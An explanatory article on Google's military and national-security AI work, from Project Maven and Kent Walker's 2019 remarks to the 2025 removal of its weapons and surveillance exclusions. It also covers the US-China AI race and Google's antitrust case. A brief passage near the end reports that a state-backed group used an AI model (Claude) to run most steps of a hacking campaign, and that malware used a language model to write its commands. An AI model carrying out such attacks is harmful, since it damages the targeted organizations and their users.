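# Kent Walker on Google, defense work and AI for national security

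## What did Walker say in November 2019 about Project Maven and defense work?

Kent Walker is Google's president of global affairs and one of its main public voices on military work. In 2018, staff protests led Google to give up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to recognize objects in drone video. That year Google also published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google removed the list in February 2025 and reached a new AI agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, and that staff objections had little effect this time.

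On 5 November 2019, Walker told a conference in Washington that leaving Maven had been a decision about one contract, and that Google was eager for more defense work as long as it was not weapons work. He was then senior vice president for global affairs and, according to *Google's Defense Dilemma* (Brustein and Bergen, 2019), chief legal officer.

### Project Maven and the 2018 exclusions

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 because it had far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) gives the example of the Gorgon Stare sensor system, which kept 21 analysts busy full-time on just 15 percent of its video. Maven's software was to label buildings and other objects in such footage so that analysts could focus on the footage that mattered.

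Google won its Maven contract in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor. The Intercept (2018) described this arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's part. Executives later told staff that the job was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that they saw the potential for $250 million a year. The Next Web (2018) reported that in one email chain about Maven, a defense sales employee wrote that the government was "really fast-tracking" Google's cloud security certificate, which she called "priceless".

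Most employees learned of the Maven contract from the press in March 2018. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Bloomberg later put the number of signatures above 4,000. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not seek another Maven contract.

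Accounts differ on when the work stopped, but the better evidence points to March 2019. The Intercept (2019) gave that month as the contract's end in a report on an email that Walker had just sent about the handover, and a defense reporter at the November panel also said the work ended in early 2019. VentureBeat wrote that Google had pledged to end the contract by the end of 2019.

The AI Principles followed within days of Greene's announcement. They set seven objectives for Google's AI work and then named four kinds of application that the company would not "design or deploy". As Google published them, the 2018 exclusions were:

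- "Technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm." Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
- Weapons, and any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people."
- Any technology that collects or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms."
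- Anything else with a purpose that "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights."

Unlike the harm clause, which is a balancing test, the weapons clause has no exception for a good cause and no expiry date. But whether it applies depends on a technology's principal purpose, which leaves a great deal of military work outside it. In the same document, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2018) mocked the inclusion of training, as if training soldiers had nothing to do with injuring people.

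It is hard to say whether the clause would have ruled out Maven. Software that labels objects in a video is not a weapon, but whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how people use the labels. Google never had to decide, because it had already declined to continue its work on the project.

### Why officials attacked Google over China

Google's withdrawal would have annoyed the Pentagon in any case, but the AI research lab it had announced in Beijing in December 2017 turned that annoyance into an accusation of disloyalty. MacroPolo's *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018) called the lab Google's most significant move into China since it left the search market there in 2010.

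Robert Work, the former deputy secretary of defense who had started Maven, compared the two decisions in June 2018. China follows a policy of "civil-military fusion", under which its army has relationships with every major company and university, so Work expected the Chinese military to use anything that came out of the Beijing lab. Google's staff had rejected what he called the "absolutely least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could have asked of them. He granted that Maven's analysis might lead to a strike, but argued that it might also save 500 people from an attack, and that the employees who ignored this had created "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves.

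In the Senate on 14 March 2019, Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan (not the General Shanahan who ran Maven) spoke of Google's "support to China and their lack of support" for his department, according to *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD* (Doubleday, 2019). Senator Josh Hawley then asked whether Google was refusing to work with the Pentagon. The transcript in *In Exchange with Hawley* (Senator Hawley's office, 2019) shows that Shanahan would not go as far as "refuse" but described "a lack of willingness". General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first agreed that Google's work in China helped the Chinese military indirectly, then corrected himself and called it "more of a direct benefit".

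In July the investor Peter Thiel, whose company Palantir competed with Google, joined the criticism. Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's 'Seemingly Treasonous' Acts* reported that he called Google's conduct "seemingly treasonous", citing both its cooperation with China and the lapsed Pentagon contract.

Dunford's claim of a "direct benefit" to the Chinese military went beyond the public evidence. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* that open sources held no definitive proof of it, but she thought the risk of indirect help was real. Two of Google's current or potential partners, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, were committed to the fusion policy. Google denied working with the Chinese military. Amazon, Apple, IBM and Microsoft ran research centers in China too. Google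 stood out because it had also withdrawn from a Pentagon program, and Walker could do something about that part of the comparison.

### The panel of 5 November 2019

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to advise on the subject, hosted the conference. Walker shared the stage with Eric Schmidt and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, and none of the three had much reason to press the others. Schmidt, Google's former chairman, chaired the commission and still advised Google's parent company, Alphabet. He also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory group, and he and the board had recommended what became Maven. Shanahan had been Maven's first director and now led the Joint AI Center, the Pentagon office for spreading AI through the armed forces. Schmidt said he wanted "to put to bed this notion" that Silicon Valley wouldn't work with the military.

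Walker said he had found it "frustrating" to hear doubts about Google's commitment to national security. Defense Daily printed the longest version of his remarks on Maven, in which he said Google had been right to "press the reset button" until it could develop its own AI principles, internal standards and review processes. "But that was a decision focused on a discrete contract," he said, not a broader statement about Google's willingness to work with the Department of Defense or the National Security Agency.

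Walker's "reset" account has some support, though it omits the protest. Greene wrote in a June 2018 post for Google that the company saw the need for a set of principles when it first considered the contract. But she had also conceded to staff that the backlash drove the decision not to renew it, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by The Washington Times (2018).

The dates also raise doubts about Walker's account. The principles appeared in June 2018, with nine months of the Maven contract still to run. By that December, Walker was describing a review system that had already completed more than 100 reviews. If Google had only been waiting for rules and a process, it had both before the contract expired, yet it still let the contract lapse. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* noted that Walker stopped short of saying on stage that Google would take up Maven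 again.

Walker also said Google was helping Shanahan's center with cybersecurity, healthcare and business automation. It was working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on making AI systems less brittle, detecting deepfakes, and finding ways to keep computer hardware improving as chip miniaturization slowed. Breaking Defense's *Google To Pentagon* adds that Google was "priming the pump" for work on simulation, training and recruiting.

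"We are eager to do more," Walker said, adding that Google was "pursuing actively additional certifications", the security approvals a cloud supplier needs before it can hold the government's more sensitive data, including classified data. This was the most concrete sign of intent he mentioned, because a company has little use for such approvals unless it means to take on secret work.

Walker defended Google's record in China by saying it did less there than its competitors. He said that after losing intellectual property in the 2010 cyberattacks, Google had chosen "to scope our operations in China very carefully". Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* quotes him as saying the work was limited to "advertising and work supporting an open source platform".

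That description was narrow for a company with an AI lab in Beijing, and it fits only if the lab's research counts as support for the platform. It also could have applied only recently, since by Google's own account Dragonfly, a censored Chinese search engine, remained a company project until that July. Open-source research answers only part of Work's complaint, because spies gain little by stealing what is already public, but the Chinese army can read it too.

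Shanahan defended Maven. "It was not a weapons project. It is not a weapons project," he said. He added that Google's engineers had worked to the end of the contract and delivered products that pleased him, though some had felt "a little bit ostracized" by colleagues. He blamed the trouble on secrecy, and mainly on Google's choice not to talk about its role.

His claim accurately describes the software, which analyzed video from unarmed drones. The protesters objected to what that analysis could lead to. Their letter spoke of helping with military surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes", and Work, who sided with Shanahan, had agreed that the analysis could lead to "us taking a shot". Liz O'Sullivan, who had quit another Maven contractor, Clarifai, in protest, told VentureBeat that an object detector built for civilians can also be used in a weapon. She added that engineers on a partly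 classified project may be unable to find out which they are building. Greater openness from Google would have lessened the surprise but would not have resolved her objection.

### Walker's reasons for avoiding weapons

Walker ruled out work on weapons in November 2019. "It's a nascent technology," he said, and Google wanted to be "very, very careful" about applying AI to weapons. It was not pursuing the area "given our background". Breaking Defense quotes him saying much the same: "We recognize the limits of our experience in that area."

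Both of Walker's reasons could stop applying as the technology matures and Google gains experience by taking on more defense work. Neither implies that building AI for weapons would be wrong for a company that knew how. The text of the 2018 exclusion would have applied equally if the technology were reliable and Google's engineers had long experience in the arms industry. Someone who held only Walker's reasons would expect to revisit the question in a few years, but the published rule gave no reason to expect that.

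Google did promise "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time" in the principles, so it had never called them permanent. But that promise covers the whole document, and nothing in the weapons clause suggests that the clause was provisional.

Walker described the caution about weapons as part of a general habit of looking for unintended uses, and gave lip-reading as an example. By then Google had a formal procedure for such cases, which Walker had described in a December 2018 post. A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment, a group of senior experts gave technical advice, and a council of senior executives made the hardest decisions. According to an outline by Google, the process resembles case law because reviewers apply earlier decisions and each new one can become a precedent. Reviewers can approve a project, refuse it or ask for changes. They held back a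 general-purpose facial recognition service, for example.

The lip-reading project trained computers to recognize speech from video of a speaker's face. This could help deaf people follow a conversation, but it could also let someone eavesdrop from across a street. Walker has told the story at least three times, and his account has changed. In the 2018 post, he wrote that Google modified the research to make clear its benefits and the model's limitations. At the 2019 panel, he said Google reviewed the project until it was confident that the technology would work only for one-on-one conversation and not for long-range surveillance. In July 2025, according to the transcript of Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era* (2025), he described a model that was good at recognizing speech "at a distance". He said Google held off on a paper about it and published only the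 close-up part that would help people with hearing difficulties.

In the 2019 account, the technology lacked the dangerous capability, whereas in the 2025 account Google had that capability and withheld it. The later account makes a stronger case for internal review because Google gave something up. It also suggests that the 2019 assurance was true only of what Google chose to release.

The method in every version is to find the likely misuse, separate it from the good use, and release only the good use. This works when Google owns the research and decides what to release. A military customer decides for itself how to use what it gets, and Greene had admitted in 2018 that Google "can not control all downstream uses" of its technology.

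In an email in early 2019, Walker said that another, unnamed company would take over Maven's drone work and run some of it on "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform". He specified that this meant basic computing, not Google's AI services. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor. The principles give a basis for that decision, because under them reviewers are supposed to consider whether Google is supplying general-purpose tools or building something custom. Renting out servers plainly involves Google less than training the model does. Still, the review had cleared Google's computers to go on supporting the program after thousands of employees had protested and Google had publicly withdrawn.

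### From JEDI to the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability

By the time Walker spoke, Google had turned away from another Pentagon contract besides Maven. In October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single cloud-computing system for the military worth up to $10 billion. In a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing race*, the company said it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract were beyond the government certifications it held at the time. It added that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed more than one vendor.

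Google did have a certification problem. Firstpost reported that it had provisional approval to handle government data at the "moderate" level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances. A skeptic could say that the principles gave Google a dignified way out of a contest it was not equipped to win. Thomas Kurian, who succeeded Greene, came close to supporting that reading in November 2021. Nextgov's *Google wants a place on the next big DOD cloud contract* (2021) quotes him as writing that Google Cloud "was not in a position to bid" on JEDI because of the classification levels and other technical requirements, and only then turning to the principles. But he made a specific point about the principles, which was that a sole supplier would have had to serve every project the Pentagon ran on the system, including some that Google's rules forbade.

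"Discrete contract" is therefore a fair description of the Maven decision, but it understates the consequences. Google never refused defense work in general, as its principles made clear. But four months after writing those principles in response to the Maven protest, Google said they had helped keep it out of a contract worth about a thousand times the $9 million it had quoted to its staff for Maven. Patrick Shanahan's phrase "lack of willingness" was harsh, but he had more than one contract as evidence.

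Later events gave more support to Walker's other claim, that Google wanted more defense work. The Pentagon scrapped JEDI and in July 2021 announced a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to be split among several companies. It named only Microsoft and Amazon as likely to qualify. Kurian wrote that Google would "absolutely bid" if invited. He said the company could now meet the security requirements for several classification levels, and that under a shared contract it would not have to bid on individual orders that conflicted with its principles.

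Google won a place on the contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle on 7 December 2022, according to DISA, the Pentagon agency that runs it. Copp and O'Brien (2022) put the total at $9 billion across the four companies. The work covers unclassified, secret and top-secret data. It extends from the continental United States to troops in the field, according to Lopez (2022) in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*. The Pentagon's chief information officer singled out the contract's value for linking forces on land, at sea and in the air.

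This is very different from veterans' healthcare, but the weapons exclusion did not rule it out, because a cloud network's principal purpose is not to injure anyone. Google had gained clearances since 2018, and the Pentagon had changed the form of the contract. The wording of the exclusions had not changed since Google withdrew from JEDI.

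## Why does Walker say the United States must lead China in AI?

In 2019 Walker talked about China mainly to defend how little Google did there. By October 2024 he was citing foreign competition as a reason for the US government to regulate AI lightly, and he soon added that the government should buy more AI. He argues that AI speeds up the rest of science, and that the country ahead in technology gains wealth and influence. To get those gains, he says, a country has to use a technology widely as well as invent it. He concludes that the government should adopt AI faster and share the work of cyber defense with companies like Google.

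### From faster science to national power

In *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, an essay for the Aspen Institute, Walker called AI "a breakthrough in how we create breakthroughs", and he has used versions of the phrase ever since. The idea is that AI is a research tool, so a lead in AI should produce a lead in medicine, materials and quantum computing. At the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, he added that AI speeds up work on quantum computers, which then speed up AI. He expected working quantum computers by 2030.

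In April 2025, Walker gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to Washington AI Network's *Google's Kent Walker Calls for Unified Standards on AI*, Google's open release of more than 200 million protein structures greatly sped up drug discovery. This is good evidence that AI helps science but poor evidence that it gives one country an advantage, since a laboratory in Shanghai can download the structures as easily as one in Boston. A lead in AI brings a lead in science only if the leading country keeps its best tools to itself or makes better use of them.

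Walker used history to link technology to power. He told the Aspen audience that Britain dominated the century before the First World War because it dominated steel and coal, and that the United States dominated the next through mass production and materials science. This account is too simple, because Britain also had an empire and the largest navy, and two world wars wrecked many of America's competitors. But Walker's argument only requires that industrial leadership helped, which is hard to dispute.

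It is harder to say how much a short lead is worth. If China gets equally good tools a few months after the United States does, American science gains a few months, unless early gains make later ones easier. The quantum loop was the closest Walker came at Aspen to explaining how that might happen.

### Invention and use

Walker said at Aspen that the United States often invents a technology first but doesn't deploy it best. He mentioned television and color printers, which other countries now manufacture. He recommended Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which he took to show that a "diffusion economy" matters as much as an innovative one. Diffusion means getting a technology to the people and companies that can use it. Walker thinks wide use also improves the tools.

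Walker believed that China was doing this well. He said it had launched a program called AI Plus and was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and that 200,000 Chinese companies and about 600 million people were using AI. He gave no American figures for comparison. The 200,000 figure is uncertain, because Washington AI Network used the same number in April for Chinese AI startups rather than companies that use AI.

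Diffusion also involves other countries. *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google's Porat warns* (Goswami, 2026) reported that Ruth Porat, another senior Google executive, had heard the same message from heads of state: they would like to work with the United States, but would work with China if the United States were absent.

This part of Walker's argument makes sense, but it weakens the idea of a race to build the best model. A country whose best models were six months behind could still gain more from AI by adopting it sooner in its hospitals, factories and army.

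### What Walker wants from the government

In the October 2024 essay, Walker wanted the urgency of the 1960s space race but said, "We don't need government subsidies." The comparison is odd because taxpayers paid for the moon landings. He wanted favorable regulation instead. He asked for copyright exceptions that would let companies train AI on public data, with a way for websites to opt out, and he opposed a single AI regulator. He also wanted liability rules that would make businesses deploying AI, and their users, responsible for misuse within their control. Developers would be responsible for using reasonable development processes and explaining their models' limits.

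His requests grew in Google's *AI and the future of national security*, which he published on 29 January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shaken investors with a new model, an episode that wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Walker wrote that the United States held a "narrow lead" and set out three national security imperatives:

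- American companies must lead in AI chips and infrastructure. The government should support them with trade and export policies that help them outcompete China in building the data centers and platforms that people use around the world.
- The government must lead in buying and deploying the technology. The armed forces and intelligence agencies should simplify their purchasing, and the new Department of Government Efficiency could help by reducing reliance on "insecure legacy vendors".
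- Industry and government must cooperate more closely on cyber defense. Walker cited Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, two Chinese hacking campaigns against American networks, and asked both sides to act faster on threats and share what they learn about AI security.

The second item matters most for Google's military business because faster purchasing helps any supplier with a new product, and the "legacy vendors" are the companies Google would have to displace.

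Walker took much the same program to the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. In *Resilience in the AI era*, Walker (2026) asked for modernized procurement and closer cooperation among allies, and listed NATO and the American, British, German and Australian militaries among the users of Google's systems. Google's white paper for the conference, *Staying Ahead of the Shadows* (2026), argued that "Speed is security" and that democracies could not tolerate purchasing cycles that last for years.

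Google's *How we're helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats* argues against European "buy local" requirements that exclude leading suppliers. But if leadership in technology brings power, as Walker argues in the United States, a European government could reasonably conclude that it should build its own. Google answers that customers can have control without owning the supplier. Its air-gapped cloud, for example, can run with no connection to the internet or to Google. That may protect a ministry's data, but Europe would still be buying the technology from an American company.

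### How far ahead is the United States?

At the Aspen Security Forum, its executive director, Anja Manuel, predicted that China would reach parity in large language models in 2025. When the moderator asked Walker if he agreed, he said, "I think it's neck and neck," but then said that the United States had gone from being years ahead to months ahead, while China might lead in some areas. The second description, which still gives the United States a lead, matches what he had said in April, when he put the lead at "a few months" after earlier thinking it was a couple of years.

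Walker cited the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that tracks research in critical technologies, to show that the problem went beyond AI. He said the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003 and that China now led in 57. His numbers match ASPI's August 2024 report. According to Coughter's summary, the first figure covers 2003 to 2007 and the second covers 2019 to 2023, when the United States led in the other seven. China led in only three technologies in the earlier period, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*.

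But ASPI counts only research papers, specifically the 10 percent most cited in each field. A company that builds an excellent product and publishes nothing about it adds nothing to its country's score. The figures therefore don't show "who is leading in critical technologies", as Walker claimed, and ASPI cautions that the tracker does not measure a country's current level in a technology. The count reflects research effort, which may point to future strength.

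ASPI's 2026 update, which is based on a count of papers, puts China ahead in 69 of 74 technologies. One of China's latest gains is in natural language processing, the field behind chatbots, but American companies still have the best models, so a country can lead in papers without leading in products. The count is also a poor measure of diffusion, which Walker emphasizes, because it is weak evidence of who uses a technology.

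ASPI and Walker also differ on the remedy. ASPI blames the American decline on governments that spent too little on research, and on recent funding cuts. Walker's three imperatives did not include public money for research. He told the Aspen audience that AI could help reverse the figures, but China can also use AI to speed up its research.

Evidence from 2026 supports Walker's estimate of months, at least for models. In June, the research service Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A model from the Chinese company Zhipu had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI does programming tasks by itself. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing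 AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the result.

A few percent on a benchmark can still represent months of work, and the gap may widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. He cited export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

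The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centers, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units at each building, estimated how much computing equipment those units could cool, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that Horinger had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a standard unit of comparison, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much. Even at the top of the range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

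Horinger is only one site, and China could spread its chips over many. But Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centers likely to match or slightly exceed it, and Somala and Bye (2026) estimated in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. That comparison leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, so it overstates the gap between the two countries. The gap is still large, and it affects diffusion as well as research because computing power limits how many people can use a model at once.

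Epoch's researchers attribute much of Huawei's lag to American export controls, which block sales. But when Walker asked for helpful "trade and export policies" in January 2025, he was talking about helping American companies win business abroad.

### Have attackers gained new capabilities?

Walker's case for cooperation on cyber defense rested on his claim in January 2025 that "the defenders are still ahead — for now". He wrote that attackers could use generative AI to speed up and enlarge their attacks but had not yet used it "to develop novel capabilities". He relied on a threat report that Google released the same day.

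The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Attackers with no new methods can still succeed if AI makes the old ones easy enough to use, and Walker's own post described hackers breaking into American telecommunications networks, energy grids and water plants.

In February 2026 Walker wrote that "bad actors" were automating everything from reconnaissance to highly realistic phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. These uses could still count as faster versions of familiar attacks, but reports from November 2025 had already described AI doing more. Google's threat researchers described malicious software that has a language model write its commands while it runs. Russian military hackers had used one such program against Ukraine. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to carry out most of the steps in a hacking campaign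 against about 30 organizations.

So Walker's claim is out of date. It is debatable whether a program that writes its own commands is much more dangerous than an ordinary one, but a hacking campaign run mostly by AI is a new capability. This strengthens his case for cooperation on defense but undermines the reassurance he gave with it.

### The same argument in the antitrust case

The obvious objection to Walker's argument is that it serves Google. He oversees the company's legal and government affairs teams, and in November 2024, a month after the Aspen essay, he cited American technological leadership when defending Google in court.

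That August, a federal judge had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department then proposed that Google share search data with competitors and sell its Chrome browser and possibly its Android phone software. The proposal would also have barred Google from acquiring any "query-based AI product", according to ITIF (2024), a think tank that took Google's side.

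Walker replied in Google's *DOJ's staggering proposal would hurt consumers and America's global technological leadership*, and Silicon UK's *Google Labels DoJ's Structural Remedies As 'Extreme'* confirms that he wrote it. He said the plan would chill Google's investment in AI and endanger American leadership "at precisely the moment it's needed most", but he did not mention China. In April 2025, Lee-Anne Mulholland, Google's vice president of regulatory affairs, described a "fiercely competitive global race with China" in Google's *DOJ's sweeping remedies would harm America's economy and technological leadership*. She also warned that splitting off Chrome and Android could create national security risks.

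Google's defenders were already making this argument in 2021, when The Federalist's *In The Race for AI Dominance, Google Is An Unreliable Ally* complained that Google and its defenders had recruited former national security officials to oppose antitrust bills, and that Eric Schmidt had said a breakup would "set us back against China". The article argued that a company that had turned down Pentagon work while opening an AI office in Beijing could not credibly claim to be America's champion. Google has since answered much of that complaint by taking on military work. The article also argued that dynamic, competitive markets produce more innovation than large, protected companies do, and that argument still applies.

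China's own industry gives that argument some support. Walker wrote of competing with China "and its national champions", but Gul describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers, compared with three American champions. If competition among many companies is helping China catch up, it makes little sense to respond by protecting a dominant American company.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank studying how antitrust remedies for AI companies affect security, was more neutral. In IST's *Q&A* (2025), Gabrielle Tran said that antitrust law concerns competition and consumer welfare, and that courts have treated security as secondary unless it bears directly on competition. She expected more AI companies to cite security in their defense, because private companies now do most of the research that matters for security.

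Google replied that it accepted the need for a remedy, though it planned to appeal, but objected to this one. It proposed changes to the search distribution contracts at the center of the case. It also argued that Chrome and Android depend on its security systems, and Walker warned that the data-sharing plan would expose Americans' searches to "unknown foreign and domestic companies". That last danger is specific enough for a court to examine, and to reduce by controlling who receives the data and in what form, but the claim that any serious constraint on Google helps China is much harder to test.

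Chinese models have come close to American ones, and Chinese hackers have broken into American networks. But nearly all of Walker's recommendations would bring Google more customers or fewer restrictions. Google's interest doesn't make his argument false, but it is a reason to examine closely whether the recommendations follow from those facts. His point about diffusion could even count against him in the search case, because if wide use matters as much as invention, there is some reason to give smaller American companies access to data that only Google has.

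In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, declined to order the sale of Chrome or Android but ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors.

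## What did Google change in its AI principles in February 2025, and how did Walker defend it?

When Walker set out his three national security imperatives on 29 January 2025, Google's AI principles still ruled out weapons work. Tiku and De Vynck (2025), in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, found that exclusion and three others in a copy of the principles archived the next day. On 4 February, Google rewrote the principles and removed all four.

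James Manyika, Google's senior vice president for technology and society, and Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wrote the post announcing the change. Walker did not sign it. Google's *Responsible AI* began with a progress report and a safety framework, then introduced the new principles without mentioning that Google had removed the exclusions.

When reporters asked about the missing list, Google referred the news agency AFP to the same post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, received the same response. A spokesperson declined to answer specific questions from Tiku and De Vynck about weapons and surveillance. Walker defended the change at an all-staff meeting about a week later.

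### What the new text requires

Under the old principles, a project had to meet seven objectives, the first of which already required its likely benefits to "substantially exceed" the foreseeable risks. The exclusions applied "in addition to the above objectives", so they could rule out a project that met all seven.

By 2024, Google's *AI Principles* ended the list with the words "this list may evolve". Google later deleted the whole list, though a reader of that line would have expected only edits.

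The new version of Google's *AI Principles* has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It keeps the substance of the old clause on overall harm, because Google still commits to projects whose benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Nothing replaces the clauses on weapons and surveillance except a general line about promoting privacy and security.

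The 2025 principles also keep the reference to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights." In 2018 Google said it would not build technology whose purpose contravened those principles. It has replaced that limit with a promise to have procedures, described as "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms," that are meant to align its work with them.

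Those procedures could be strict or loose, because Google does not define "appropriate" oversight or explain how much it must find out about a customer before a sale. The 2018 objectives already put Google's AI under "appropriate human direction and control", so human oversight is not a new safeguard. The procedures are also supposed to serve "user goals" and "social responsibility" as well as the law. These aims may conflict if the user is an army that wants to find targets faster, and the text does not rank them.

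Manyika and Hassabis pointed out that Google's product policies and terms of use still prohibited, for example, illegal use. But those rules apply to Google's customers, whereas the 2018 list restricted what Google itself could do.

### Target-finding software under both versions

Suppose an army asks Google for software that scans live drone video, picks out people and vehicles that look like enemy forces, and sends their positions to an officer who decides whether to strike. This goes a step further than Maven, which labeled objects for analysts.

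Under the 2018 text, a reviewer would ask what the software is mainly for. It is for finding people to attack, so its purpose is very probably to "directly facilitate injury to people". Google could argue that the facilitation is indirect because an officer makes the decision, and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, noted that it was unclear which weapons the wording covered. But Google's argument would be about whether the software belongs in the excluded category. If the reviewer decides that it does, the answer is no, even if the customer is a democracy and the software is highly accurate.

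Under the 2025 text, a reviewer would consider both the customer and the software's accuracy. The reviewer would weigh fewer strikes on the wrong building against the danger that officers approve the software's suggestions too quickly. The reviewer would also have to consider the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid undue collateral damage. Manyika and Hassabis added that Google would consider whether a job needed custom research or only general-purpose technology, though they did not say which way that would count.

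Google could still supply the software to one army and refuse another, or refuse it this year and approve it next year, without changing the text of its principles.

In February 2025, Google removed a fairly clear rule on weapons and a surveillance rule that it could already have interpreted generously. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had helped write an academic letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong" in 2018. But he thought the surveillance clause left too much room, because it barred only surveillance that violated international norms. "Who and what dictates the norm?" he asked, in remarks reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

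### Walker's answer and the case for the change

The Guardian reported on 12 February that Walker had told staff that much had changed since 2018 and that it would be "good for society" for Google to take part in geopolitical discussions.

The first half of this follows from his 2019 reasons for avoiding weapons, which were always likely to stop applying. The second half is a reason to work with governments, which the 2018 principles already allowed. By 2025 Google had a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Google needed to drop the weapons clause only if governments might want something the clause forbade, or if it wanted to stop arguing about where the clause applied.

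In a longer defense, Manyika and Hassabis wrote that AI had gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology, as pervasive as mobile phones, on which countless organizations build their own applications. Walker made the same point at Aspen that July. This is a good argument against holding Google responsible for everything that anyone does with its models, but a weaker one against the 2018 clause, which was based on a technology's principal purpose. A chatbot that people mostly use for homework and office work does not become a weapon when an army buys it. The clause mattered for products or deployments built mainly to hurt people, and Google knows most about the intended use in those cases.

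They also cited shared standards from the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and NIST, the American standards agency whose risk framework Google now uses for its progress reports. Such frameworks can help a company manage the risks of a project it has taken on, but deciding whether to build weapons at all is a separate matter.

Their political argument was that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with the same values should build AI that "supports national security". This added a moral reason to the argument about competition that Walker had been making since the previous autumn. I find it persuasive as a case for doing defense work, but elected governments also break the laws of war, so a company that supports democracy still needs to judge each project.

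Hassabis made the best argument for judgment over fixed bans. Discussing a safety charter that DeepMind once wanted from Google, he told his biographer that with rules written years ahead, "you'll probably draw the lines in the wrong places". The weapons clause might be an example, because a system that shoots down incoming missiles is a weapon, but few people would want to forbid it.

Still, Google had options besides keeping the 2018 list or having none, such as adopting a narrower rule. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drafted one in March 2026, which he describes in Turner (2026), *Why I left Google DeepMind*. It would have required human control over each use of force while leaving Google free to work on defenses against missiles and other munitions, though lawyers and engineers could dispute its wording.

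### What the critics objected to

Most critics complained that Google had replaced a commitment people could check with one they couldn't. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and asked Google to justify the change and detail its safeguards. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, objected to "imprecise commitments." Google's wording supports the critics, because it would be hard to prove that the company had broken a promise to use "appropriate" oversight.

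Amnesty International was more concerned with what Google might now sell. In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), its researcher Matt Mahmoudi named mass surveillance, drones for semi-automated strikes, and target-generation software "designed to speed up the decision to kill". He was describing what the change permitted and gave no evidence that Google was building any of it. He wanted Google to restore the ban and governments to pass binding rules.

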